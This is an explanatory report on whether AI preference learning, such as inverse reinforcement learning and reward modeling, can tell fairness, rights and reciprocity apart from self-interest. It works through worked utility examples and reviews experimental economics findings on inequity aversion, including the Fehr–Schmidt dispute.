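# Whether preference learning from behavior can identify fairness and rights concerns

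## What is preference learning, and why might it capture fairness and rights?

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their actions or from how they compare options. Economists have long done this with purchases and bets, under the name of revealed preference. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) normally give a machine a fixed objective, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they have very little chance of writing that objective down completely and correctly outside board games and other artificial settings. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes that machines instead start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from evidence, most of it human behavior. It is a separate question whether such evidence can reveal a concern for fairness or for other people's rights and distinguish it from self-interest.

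### One act, several motives

Suppose Ana has ten dollars and gives five to a stranger. She may expect people to hear about the gift and trust her more, which is self-interest based on reputation. She may simply care how the stranger fares, which is altruism. She may dislike having more than he does. Economists call this inequity aversion, and its standard formula comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. She may be repaying him for returning her lost wallet that morning, which is reciprocity. Or they may have found the ten-dollar bill together, and Ana believes that half of it is his by right.

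A machine that works for Ana should act differently depending on which of these is true. If she wants a reputation, it should make sure somebody sees the gift, and it can skip the gift when nobody is looking. If she is an altruist, it might find a recipient who needs the money more. If the stranger has a right to his half, it should give him the five dollars even if someone else needs them more, unless he waives the claim.

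People draw inferences like this all the time, mostly without noticing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An onlooker sees a withdrawal, though the person might be stealing with a secret key sequence or acting in a film. If the same person steps back and does it again, the onlooker starts to wonder, and seeing a camera crew settles the question. The hand movements were the same under every explanation, so the onlooker needed a fact about the surroundings to tell which was right.

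### From rewards to behavior and back

The technical version of this inference uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the situation, such as when Ana holds ten dollars, a stranger stands in front of her, and a neighbor is watching. An action is something she can do in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behavior, and the standard assumption is that the agent seeks a high total.

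Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, does this by shrinking each reward once for every step of delay:

total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose each dollar Ana keeps is worth 1 to her, and a gift in front of the neighbor will bring her a favor worth 8 one step later. With γ = 0.75, the favor adds 6, so giving is worth 5 + 6 = 11, while keeping everything is worth 10. With γ = 0.5, the favor adds only 4, so giving is worth 9 and she keeps the money. The same motive can lead her to give or to keep everything, depending on how patient she is.

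Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the two processes duals and traces IRL to his 1998 paper and a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng. He also describes a related approach called the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act together and only the human knows the reward function that both are supposed to serve. Unlike in IRL, the human reacts to the robot's presence. For example, Ana might make a gift partly to show the robot how she likes things done.

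IRL needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions, and perfect rationality is a poor one. Russell's example is a game of chess. The loser made a move that led to a forced loss, so a machine that took every move to be the best available would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The usual remedy is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, and their errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula as

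P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability of choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it, and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option.

For Ana and her neighbor, giving has a utility of 11 and keeping has 10. With β = 1 the probability that she gives is e¹¹ / (e¹¹ + e¹⁰), or about 73 percent. With β = 3 it is about 95 percent. When there are two options, only the gap between their utilities matters, and here the gap is 1.

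It is easy to give the other motives numbers that produce the same gap. The figures below are invented but not outlandish.

| Ana's motive | Utility of keeping ten | Utility of giving five | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 10 | 11 | A later favor adds 6 to the five dollars she keeps |
| Altruism | 10 | 11 | The stranger is poorer, so five dollars raise his well-being by 10; she counts his well-being at 0.6 of her own |
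| Inequity aversion | 4 | 5 | Each dollar by which she is ahead costs her 0.6 |
| Reciprocity | 10 | 11 | Repaying the return of her wallet is worth 6 |
| Belief in his right to half | 4 | 5 | Keeping what is his costs her 6 |

Under each of the five motives, Ana gives 73 percent of the time. In the Bayesian form of IRL, a learner observing her starts with a probability for every candidate motive, multiplies each by how well that motive predicted what she did, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose we add a sixth candidate, plain self-interest that ignores reputation as well. Under this motive, keeping is worth 10 to Ana and giving is worth 5, so she gives less than 1 percent of the time. If all six candidates begin at one in six, a single gift lowers the probability of plain self-interest to about 0.2 percent and raises each of the others to about 20 percent. But further gifts in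 the same circumstances don't help the learner distinguish the other five motives, because all five predict giving at the same rate.

Another criticism of Boltzmann rationality is that it models human mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people err in systematic ways, for example when the framing of a choice changes what they pick. A learner with the wrong model of human error will treat some mistakes as preferences.

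Reward modeling applies the same formula to a different kind of evidence, a person's judgment of which of two outputs or courses of behavior is better. A model scores each one, the formula turns the difference in scores into a predicted chance that the person picks the first, and training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the judgments. A machine can then use the learned score as its reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. A rater with no money of their own at stake can compare a course of events in which Ana shares with one in which she keeps everything, and say which is better.

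Russell accepts a still wider range of evidence. His 2022 essay counts inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as behavior. This includes laws and apologies, as well as the long human record of books and films, which in his view mostly show people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Together these provide far more evidence than Ana's wallet alone.

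### The whole-history reply

The fairness objection is older than AI. Critics have complained since utility theory became widely known that it reduces everything to money and selfishness. A more specific complaint is that people care about how an outcome comes about and who is owed what, and that a score for outcomes leaves those things out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related argument that preferences fail to capture the content of human values, which people use as reasons when they form preferences. They would align AI systems with standards suited to a social role, such as a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

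The common answer is that preferences can cover much more than that. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, writes that they can be "about entire future lives and the lives of others", and that a person may rationally want a life of self-denial spent reducing other people's suffering. He asks the reader to imagine two movies, each showing a possible future life in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience. He claims that an adult could say which life they prefer or that they are indifferent. He repeats this test when he sets out his principles for beneficial machines, and writes that preferences "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". The machine's job is then to learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer".

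The argument extends to fairness. Suppose there are two ways for Ana and a stranger to end up with five dollars each. In the first, she gives him the money, and in the second, he picks her pocket. If Ana prefers the first, she has a preference between histories, meaning complete courses of events, including who did what to whom and in what order. Such a preference can also depend on whether kindness was returned, promises were kept or permission was asked. On this argument, which this report calls the whole-history reply, fairness, rights and duties therefore pose no special problem for preference-based AI.

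Russell gives an example in which how a person reaches a goal matters more than reaching it. Harriet wants to climb Everest, and a robot that considered only where she ended up might carry her to the summit. She would object strenuously because this would take away the challenge. Russell writes that a properly designed robot would count all her experiences among the consequences, and that it might have to accept her right to take a real risk of death.

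Russell has held this position since. The 2022 essay describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. When Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, wrote that people share no single set of values to align a machine with, Russell referred him to the passage in the book about predicting which life each person would prefer. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels prints that passage along with some newer remarks by Russell. In one, Russell considers a deeply held religious belief that requires killing someone, and says that the victim's right to life trumps it "every time".

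That remark seems slightly at odds with the book, where Russell gives some weight to people who believe strongly in a moral rule, because their unhappiness when someone breaks it is a real consequence, but adds that the weight is not infinite. A right that wins every time looks more like a constraint than a weight. Yet Russell immediately returns to talking about weights, and takes the example to set an upper bound on how much a religious belief can count. The two statements may be compatible, but it is not obvious that a right can be added up with other considerations.

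A preference over complete futures also differs from the reward function of IRL, which scores one step at a time. Russell identifies stationarity as the assumption that connects them. Under stationarity, if two futures begin with the same event and a person prefers one of them, the person still prefers it once the event has happened. It follows that the utility of a sequence of events is a sum of rewards, possibly discounted. Russell calls this consequence surprisingly strong and says that rational agents need not satisfy the assumption. On slides for a talk, Russell (2019) lists "non-additive, memory-laden preferences" among the complications of real human beings. For example, if people care about taking turns, whether Ben should get the concert ticket this week depends on who got it last week. A reward based only on this week's ticket cannot capture that. A designer can add last week's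 winner to the state description, but has to know that it matters.

### Representing a concern, identifying it, learning it

The whole-history reply shows that a certain kind of preference is possible, but the proposal it defends also requires a machine to learn that preference. This raises three easily confused questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether a utility function can represent the concern, the second is whether data can identify it, and the third is whether a practical learning algorithm can find it from a realistic amount of data.

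Representation is the least demanding. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms, the person's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. The axioms do not restrict what the preferences are about. They do exclude some patterns, such as preferring plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, and Russell accepts that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of what someone wants. Rights are harder to represent. The table above assigns a violation a penalty of 6, so Ana would keep all the money once the sum at stake passed twelve dollars. Anyone who thinks a right is a constraint that others may not simply weigh against benefits will say that the table describes some attitude other than respect for rights.

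Data identify a motive when no rival motive fits the same data equally well, however much data there is. This definition ignores errors from chance and small samples by assuming that the learner knows exactly how often the person would make each choice in each situation it observes. If two motives imply the same frequencies in all those situations, the data do not identify either one.

Whether a motive is identified depends on which situations the learner sees, which rival motives it considers, and its model of how motives produce choices. When the neighbor is watching, Ana's five possible motives are indistinguishable. If the neighbor is away and Ana knows nobody will ever find out, the favor disappears. The reputation-seeker then gives less than 1 percent of the time, while the other four versions of Ana still give 73 percent of the time. The neighbor's absence plays the same role as the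 camera crew at the cash machine. The ambiguity would be harmless if the learner only had to predict what Ana does in front of her neighbor, but it matters when the learner acts for her in a new situation.

Some rivals survive every change of scene that the learner can arrange, and one of the clearest examples comes from Russell's own book. He models Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's, and then notes that she may also envy him. An Alice who cares a lot and also envies Bob, he writes, is hard to distinguish from one who cares a little and envies nobody. A line of algebra shows how hard. Write a and b for the two people's well-being, C for the caring factor and E for the weight of envy, and let the gap between them count in the same way whether Alice is behind or ahead:

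a + C·b − E·(b − a) = (1 + E)·a + (C − E)·b

With C = 0.8 and E = 0.2, this comes to 1.2a + 0.6b, or 1.2(a + 0.5b). The envious Alice therefore ranks every division of well-being exactly as an Alice with a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy would. The factor of 1.2 makes her choices look slightly less noisy, but a learner cannot use that unless it already knows her β. A utility function can represent either Alice, but in this model the learner cannot distinguish them, however many choices between divisions it observes.

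Russell writes that if a preference had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. Two motives may lead to different choices only in a situation that nobody has ever faced, or that would be unethical to set up in an experiment. Russell's test would count these as different preferences because it includes hypothetical choices, but a learner that only observes what people have actually done cannot tell them apart.

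The remaining question is whether there is enough data. Russell is hopeful, because examples of human behavior are abundant. He thinks it is reasonable to expect one predictive model for each person on Earth, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote his book, though he says the predictions will be highly uncertain and incomplete. The amount of data needed depends on how much the rival motives differ in the behavior they predict. Suppose Ana would give 73 percent of the time under her true motive and 71 percent under another. The data can identify the true motive, since the frequencies differ. But a learner that starts out undecided needs roughly three thousand of her choices, on average, before the odds reach twenty to one, and her motives must not change in the meantime. Many more details might matter to a preference over whole histories than to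 a preference about giving five dollars, and some critics hold that a utility function with that much freedom can be made to fit any behavior.

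## Which choices separate inequity aversion from self-interest?

Inequity aversion is a good test case because economists have reduced it to a formula with only two numbers per person. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposed the formula to explain why people share in some laboratory games and take all they can in others. The formula makes testable predictions, and we can calculate how much a given choice reveals about the two numbers.

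Write x for a person's own payoff and y for the other person's. For two people, the utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the penalties applies at a time. Each unit by which the person is behind costs α, and each unit by which they are ahead costs β. When Ana lost 0.6 for every dollar by which she was ahead of the stranger, her β was 0.6. (The rationality parameter in the Boltzmann formula usually has the same letter but is unrelated. It is k from here on.)

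With n people, person i compares their own payoff with everyone else's, one at a time, and averages the penalties:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)]·Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)]·Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other n − 1 people. Gaps among those others don't count.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They find a β of 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead. They set no upper limit on α, so a person could have an α of 4 and give up a dollar to make a richer person $1.25 poorer. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but they leave them out because they would hardly change the results of the games in the paper.

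### Three choices over ten units

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Suppose Ana has ten units and gives away s of them, where s is at most 5. Her utility is

(10 − s) − β·(10 − 2s) = 10·(1 − β) + (2β − 1)·s

Each unit Ana gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so she gives five if her β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Giving nothing therefore shows only that β is at most 0.5. If Ana's β is 0.4, she would pay up to 67 cents to get a dollar to someone poorer, but in this game she acts like someone who doesn't care about the other person.

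Watching Ana choose repeatedly may not reveal whether she is averse to inequity. Suppose her only options are to keep ten or give five, and she makes Boltzmann-rational errors. If her β is 0.4, keeping is worth 6 and giving is worth 5, so she gives 27 percent of the time when the rationality parameter k is 1. If she is selfish, the options are worth 10 and 5, and she also gives 27 percent of the time when k is 0.2. A learner that doesn't know k therefore can't tell from these choices whether Ana is mildly averse to inequity or selfish and more prone to error.

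Choices in which equality reduces Ana's own payoff can separate inequity aversion from self-interest. Suppose Ana can choose either ten for herself and nothing for the other person, or seven for each of them. The mildly fair Ana values these options at 6 and 7 and picks equality 73 percent of the time. The careless selfish Ana picks it 35 percent of the time, and no value of k can make a selfish person pick it more than half the time.

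In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half, whereas the formula predicts that they would give either nothing or half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction and suggest making the penalty for being ahead nonlinear. That would fix the prediction but give a learner more to estimate.

Self-interest explains behavior less well in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of the ten units to a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Accepting an offer of 2 leaves the responder 6 behind, for a utility of 2 − 6α, while rejecting it gives 0. A responder who rejects therefore has an α of at least 1/3. If the same person would accept 3, for a utility of 3 − 4α, then α is at most 3/4. In general, the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), so responses to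 a list of hypothetical offers can confine α to a narrow range. A purely selfish responder would accept every offer, except perhaps an offer of nothing.

A proposer's motive is harder to infer. An offer of 5 might come from someone with a β of 0.6, who would have shared anyway, or from someone selfish who fears rejection. If a selfish proposer thinks that an offer of 4 has an 80 percent chance of acceptance and an offer of 3 has a 60 percent chance, those offers earn 4.8 and 4.2 on average, which is less than the 5 from an even split that is sure to be accepted. A selfish proposer would also be fairly generous under Fehr and Schmidt's own assumptions about responders, which are that 30 percent accept anything, 30 percent insist on at least a quarter, 30 percent on at least a third and 10 percent on at least four ninths. An offer of nothing then earns a selfish proposer 3 units on average,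 an offer of a quarter earns 4.5, and an offer of a third earns 6, the most any offer can earn.

In some markets, people's choices can't be used to infer α or β. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the game's only equilibrium outcome, whatever the players' values of α and β, so it isn't evidence that the players were purely self-interested. No proposer can prevent an unequal result alone, so even one who hates inequality does better by outbidding the rest.

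### Ahead and behind

Dictator choices have a further weakness. While Ana is ahead, her utility simplifies to

x − β·(x − y) = (1 − β)·x + β·y

This is also the utility of a linear altruist, who adds a fixed fraction of the other person's payoff to their own. With a β of 0.4, the fraction is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. As long as Ana never falls behind, her choices can't show whether she dislikes inequality or cares about the other person.

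While she is behind, her utility is instead

x − α·(y − x) = (1 + α)·x − α·y

When she has less than the other person, the other's payoff counts against her own. An altruist would never pay to make the other person poorer, but someone with a positive α sometimes would, for example by rejecting a low ultimatum offer. The envy of Russell's Alice couldn't be distinguished from a smaller caring factor because it worked the same way whether she was ahead or behind. Under inequity aversion, the weight on the other's payoff changes sign at equality, which a learner can detect if it sees choices from both sides. Rejections alone aren't enough, because a spiteful person, who dislikes the other's gains everywhere, would also reject a low offer.

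A more general form, from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's work of 2002, covers all these motives. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, use a version of it to organize their survey of the field:

U = (1 − σ)·x + σ·y when behind
U = (1 − ρ)·x + ρ·y when ahead or equal

Here σ and ρ are the weights on the other person's payoff. Inequity aversion means a negative σ and a positive ρ, with σ = −α and ρ = β.

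Charness and Rabin themselves favored a different motive, in which people care about the total and about whoever has least:

U = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)·(x + y)]

Here λ is the weight on everyone's welfare, and δ divides that weight between the poorest person and the total. Suppose both are 0.5. When the person is ahead, their utility is 0.75x + 0.5y, which rescales to a ρ of 0.4, so they make the same choices as an inequity-averse person with a β of 0.4. When the person is behind, their utility is x + 0.25y, so σ is 0.2 and the two people's choices diverge.

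Charness and Rabin collected choices from roughly 220 undergraduates in 29 games and allocation tasks. In one task, 69 percent chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Inequity aversion predicts the opposite choice, but a selfish person might also have chosen as they did, since both options gave the chooser 400. In another task, half the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Neither a selfish person nor an inequity-averse one would give up 25 to add 350 to the other person's payoff.

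Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, turned the comparison into a general test. Each person completes lists of choices between an equal split and an unequal one. The unequal split puts the chooser behind in some lists and ahead in others. Within each list, the chooser's own payoff in the unequal split varies from row to row, and the learner looks for the row at which the chooser switches from the equal split to the unequal one.

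Suppose the equal split is ten units each. In one list the other person's unequal payoff is 15, and in the other it is 5. The table gives the smallest whole number of units for which each type would leave the equal split. The weights are invented.

| Type | σ (behind) | ρ (ahead) | Needed when the other gets 15 | Needed when the other gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9 | 12 |
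| Inequity-averse | −0.5 | 0.25 | 12 | 12 |
| Spiteful | −0.5 | −0.5 | 12 | 9 |

Each type gives a different pair of answers, but neither column alone separates all the types. The altruist and the inequity-averse person both demand 12 when the other person gets 5, and the inequity-averse person and the spiteful person both demand 12 when the other gets 15.

Kerschbamer's non-parametric test sorts people by the direction of their concern without assuming that utility follows straight lines, but it assumes that the strength of the concern depends only on whether the other person has more or less than the chooser. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally holds.

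The results depend heavily on who takes the test. Fehr and Charness collect the shares, in percent, from several samples:

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequity-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 students, Austria | 33.7 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 48.9 |
| 280 students, Germany | 29.3 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 58.3 |
| 885 people, Denmark | 47.1 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 people, United States | 27.5 | 41.9 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
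| 2,794 people, Germany | 13.4 | 64.8 | 14.0 | 5.0 |

A learner that took its starting probabilities from students would badly overestimate selfishness in the wider population. It would need a lot of evidence to correct the mistake if most of it came from choices like those in the plain dictator game, where mild inequity aversion looks like selfishness.

### The poorest person, the total and the fair share

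Observing people's choices both when they have more than someone else and when they have less still doesn't separate some motives. When a richer person gives to a poorer one, the gap shrinks and the worst-off person gains. If the recipient gains more than the giver loses, the total also rises. Adding a third person helps separate these motives.

Suppose Ana gets 8 whatever she decides. The first option gives the other two people 12 and 4, and the second gives them 9 and 3. The first has the higher total, 24 against 20, and leaves the poorest person better off. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives Ana a penalty of 2α + 2β under the first option and 0.5α + 2.5β under the second. Since α is at least as large as β, an inequity-averse Ana picks the second, even though both other people get less.

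Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel ran distribution experiments in 2004 with roughly 380 students of economics and business. According to Fehr and Charness, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that inequality aversion matters only where it coincides with a wish to help the least well-off, known as maximin. The choices also showed a robust wish to raise the group's total. Later studies challenged how far this generalizes, because people who don't study economics put substantially more weight on equality relative to the total than economists do. The result is still a reason to be careful about inferring inequity aversion from gifts to the poor, since the same gifts fit maximin. The two motives favor different choices when equality would require making someone worse off.

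What people compare their payoffs with also matters. Fehr and Schmidt take equality as the fair outcome because participants in their experiments are strangers who are randomly assigned roles and given money that nobody has earned. Outside such experiments, people may have unequal claims. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues tested this in 2007 by having participants invest money at a randomly assigned twofold or fourfold return. Pairs then pooled their output, and each person proposed a division.

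Suppose two people each invest 100 and produce 400 and 200. A strict egalitarian divides the 600 equally. A liberal egalitarian, who rewards investment but ignores luck, does the same here because the investments were equal. A libertarian thinks each person should keep what they produced, so a libertarian with the lucky return takes 400, which looks rather selfish if the standard is an equal split. The learner can check whether this is selfishness by observing the same person in the unlucky position, where a libertarian would keep 200 and leave the other person 400.

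Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 percent of their participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. These estimates assume that everyone holds one of the three ideals. Fehr and Charness would prefer methods that infer each person's standard from the data. They note that researchers too often call people selfish for not sharing when those people may think sharing would be unfair.

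### What the proposer expected

A proposer may make the same offer out of fairness or fear of rejection, so a learner that sees only offers can't separate preferences from expectations. Many studies deal with this by assuming that proposers know the true acceptance rates. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, instead asked proposers what acceptance rates they expected.

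The experiment used an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Of the 1,410 members contacted, 1,263 completed it, and the analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game, along with 260 proposers and 251 passive recipients in a dictator game. Proposers chose among eight unequal splits of ten euros. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each split. After choosing, each ultimatum proposer estimated how many people out of a hundred would accept, or in some groups reject, each offer.

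The proposers' estimates differed substantially from the responders' actual behavior. A model that used these estimates predicted offers better than one that assumed accurate expectations, both for the choices Bellemare and colleagues used to fit it and for new ones. They also found that optimistic proposers tended to be less bothered by getting less than the other player. A learner that treats expectations and preferences as independent may therefore attribute an offer entirely to optimism when a difference in preferences is part of the cause.

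Bellemare and colleagues added squared terms to the two penalties in their utility function, and they estimated that the dislike of being behind grows with the gap, but at a slowing rate. Young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality than others. They also used the preferences estimated from the ultimatum game to predict what the separate group of dictators would give, and the predicted distribution was very close to the real one.

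This is some of the best evidence that a learner can recover fairness preferences from strategic choices if it also measures beliefs. The belief reports may be unreliable, though, because proposers gave them after making their offers and earned nothing for accuracy. Someone who had offered half out of fairness might have exaggerated the risk of rejection to make the offer look shrewd. The successful dictator prediction is evidence against any large distortion of this kind, but it concerns the distribution across the population, so it can't show that the model got each individual right.

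### The dispute over fitted parameters

The formula's early success was partly due to how Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of α and β. They picked a distribution that was consistent with ultimatum game data, then used it to account for behavior in four other games. Two were competitive markets, and two were public good games, in which players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In one of the public good games, players could punish those who contributed little.

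Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, objected that ultimatum data cannot supply such a distribution. Responses to low offers reveal α and proposals reveal β, so unless the same people play both roles, the data don't show which values of α go with which values of β. Fehr and Schmidt needed that pairing to explain the public good game with punishment. The dictator calculation above also suggests that offers of half show only that β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of 0.6 to all the proposers who made such offers, 40 percent of the total.

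Shaked showed that the choice of β matters in a market where one proposer faces five competing responders. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that the proposer can keep everything if at least one responder has an α of 0 and the proposer's β is below 5/6. If 30 percent of people have an α of 0, the chance that at least one of the five responders does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. This roughly matched the experiment, where about 80 percent of responders would accept 2 percent of the money or less. But a β of 0.84 fits an offer of half just as well as 0.6 does. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.84, 40 percent of proposers would have had a β too high to keep everything, and the prediction would have dropped from 83 to 50 percent.

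Shaked published a version with Ken Binmore, *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010), which uses the inequity aversion literature as a case study to argue for stricter standards. In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009), Fehr and Schmidt, who devised the formula, deny that they ever claimed to have found a unique distribution. They point out that their original paper called the exercise a first test and "rather crude", and proposed new experiments for a rigorous one. They also argue that Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, in which the framing of a game triggers one of many social norms, can fit any result because nobody has specified the norms in advance.

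The exchange ended without agreement. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis defended the theory in *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) and called the critique deeply flawed. In their rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked insist that neither reply refuted any of their factual claims, and they reject the suggestion that they had withdrawn some of Shaked's earlier charges.

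Shaked was right about identification, and Fehr and Schmidt's reply more or less concedes this by saying that they had many degrees of freedom in choosing a distribution. The original paper was candid, but Shaked has a better case that their later survey was misleading, because it described the same exercise as a calibration that gives "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. None of this refutes the formula. Researchers can fill the gap Shaked found by measuring α and β in a group of people and then giving the same people a different task.

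### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with 72 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of them economists. Each participant played four games once, learned what the others had done only at the end, and was paid for one game drawn at random. Eleven people gave answers that did not yield a unique value for α or β, so the main analysis covers the other 61.

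Blanco and colleagues estimated α from an ultimatum game in which each participant said which of 21 possible offers out of £20 they would accept. They estimated β from a modified dictator game, much like the ten-or-seven choice above. Participants chose repeatedly between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and an equal split that rose from nothing each to £20 each. If a participant is indifferent between the £20 and an equal split of £v each, then 20 − 20β = v, so β = 1 − v/20. The average participant switched to the equal split at about £11 each, which implies a β of about 0.45.

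The formula then predicts choices in the two remaining games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, one player moves before the other. If both cooperate, each gets £14. If the second mover defects after the first has cooperated, the second mover gets £17 and the first gets £7, which the formula values at 17 − 10β for the second mover. A second mover with a β above 0.3 should therefore reciprocate cooperation. In the public good game, each pound contributed returns 70 pence to each player. Contributing a pound costs the contributor 30 pence and narrows the gap by a pound, so the threshold for someone who is ahead is again 0.3.

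The formula had considerable predictive power for the group as a whole, but a person's α and β often did little to predict what that person did in the other games. In one case, the formula had some success with individuals but failed for the group. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person.

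A model can predict a group's behavior accurately while failing to predict what its members do. If 40 of 100 people cooperate in each of two games, a model that predicts 40 both times will match the totals even if few people cooperate in both. That may be enough for an economist who wants to predict how a market will behave, but Russell's proposal calls for a predictive model of each person, so the individual failures matter more. Some of the failure may come from noise, since each person played each game only once and one careless answer could distort their α or β. Repeated measurements would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

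Later estimates add evidence that concern for fairness extends beyond a few games. Fehr and Charness conclude from the evidence as a whole that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. Three recent studies of broad samples in Denmark and Switzerland sorted people by their choices without fixing the number of types beforehand. Each found an altruistic group, a predominantly selfish group and an inequity-averse group, which was the largest.

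Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi pooled 297 estimates from 41 articles in 2022. Fehr and Charness report that the average weight on the other person's payoff was −0.533 when a player was behind and 0.326 when ahead, which is consistent with inequity aversion. But the averages depend on the kind of game. The average weight when behind was −0.266 in dictator experiments and −0.727 in strategic games such as the ultimatum game. For a responder offered 2 out of ten units, an α of 0.266 makes accepting worth 2 − 6 × 0.266, or about 0.4, so the responder accepts. An α of 0.727 makes accepting worth about −2.4, so the responder rejects. Fehr and Charness note that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. A responder who rejects the 2 may object to how the proposer has treated them as well as to the gap.

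## Can reciprocity be told apart from a concern for outcomes?

A responder who objects only to the gap between the two payoffs should treat an offer of 2 out of 10 the same way whatever else the proposer could have offered, while one who objects to unkind treatment should care what the alternative was. Taking 8 was greedy if the proposer passed up an even split, but leaving 2 was fairly generous if the only other choice was to keep all 10. The final payoffs are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them whether the proposer was kind.

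### The offer the proposer didn't make

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with four small ultimatum games. In each game the proposer chose between two offers. One was always 8–2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5–5, 2–8, 10–0 or a second copy of 8–2. Each of the 45 responders said in advance how they would answer either offer. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2006), who reanalyze the data in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, give the counts:

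| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 20 of 45 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 12 of 45 | 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 8 of 45 | 18% |
| 10–0 | 4 of 45 | 9% |

A utility function that depends only on the two payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, predicts the same rejection rate in every row. Falk and colleagues conclude that such models can't fully capture negative reciprocity, the willingness to pay to punish unkind treatment. But the payoffs matter too. Eight people rejected 8–2 even when the proposer had no real choice, presumably because they disliked the gap or the proposer's gain.

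In the first and last rows, a record of events would look the same whenever a responder rejected the offer of 2, so a learner also has to know what the proposer could have done instead. The whole-history reply can allow for this if a history includes the options people didn't take, but a video or a bank statement usually leaves them out.

Another way to remove intentions is to let chance make the first move. Charness and Haruvy (1999), in *Altruism, Equity, and Reciprocity in a Gift-Exchange Experiment*, describe an ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount. The smallest share responders would accept averaged 29 percent when a self-interested person made the offer and 12 percent when a random device did. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, similarly report that both rewards and punishments were significantly weaker when chance determined the first mover's action. Random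 moves are a useful check on the ultimatum results that depend on adding a 5–5 option, because that option might also change what responders regard as a normal payoff.

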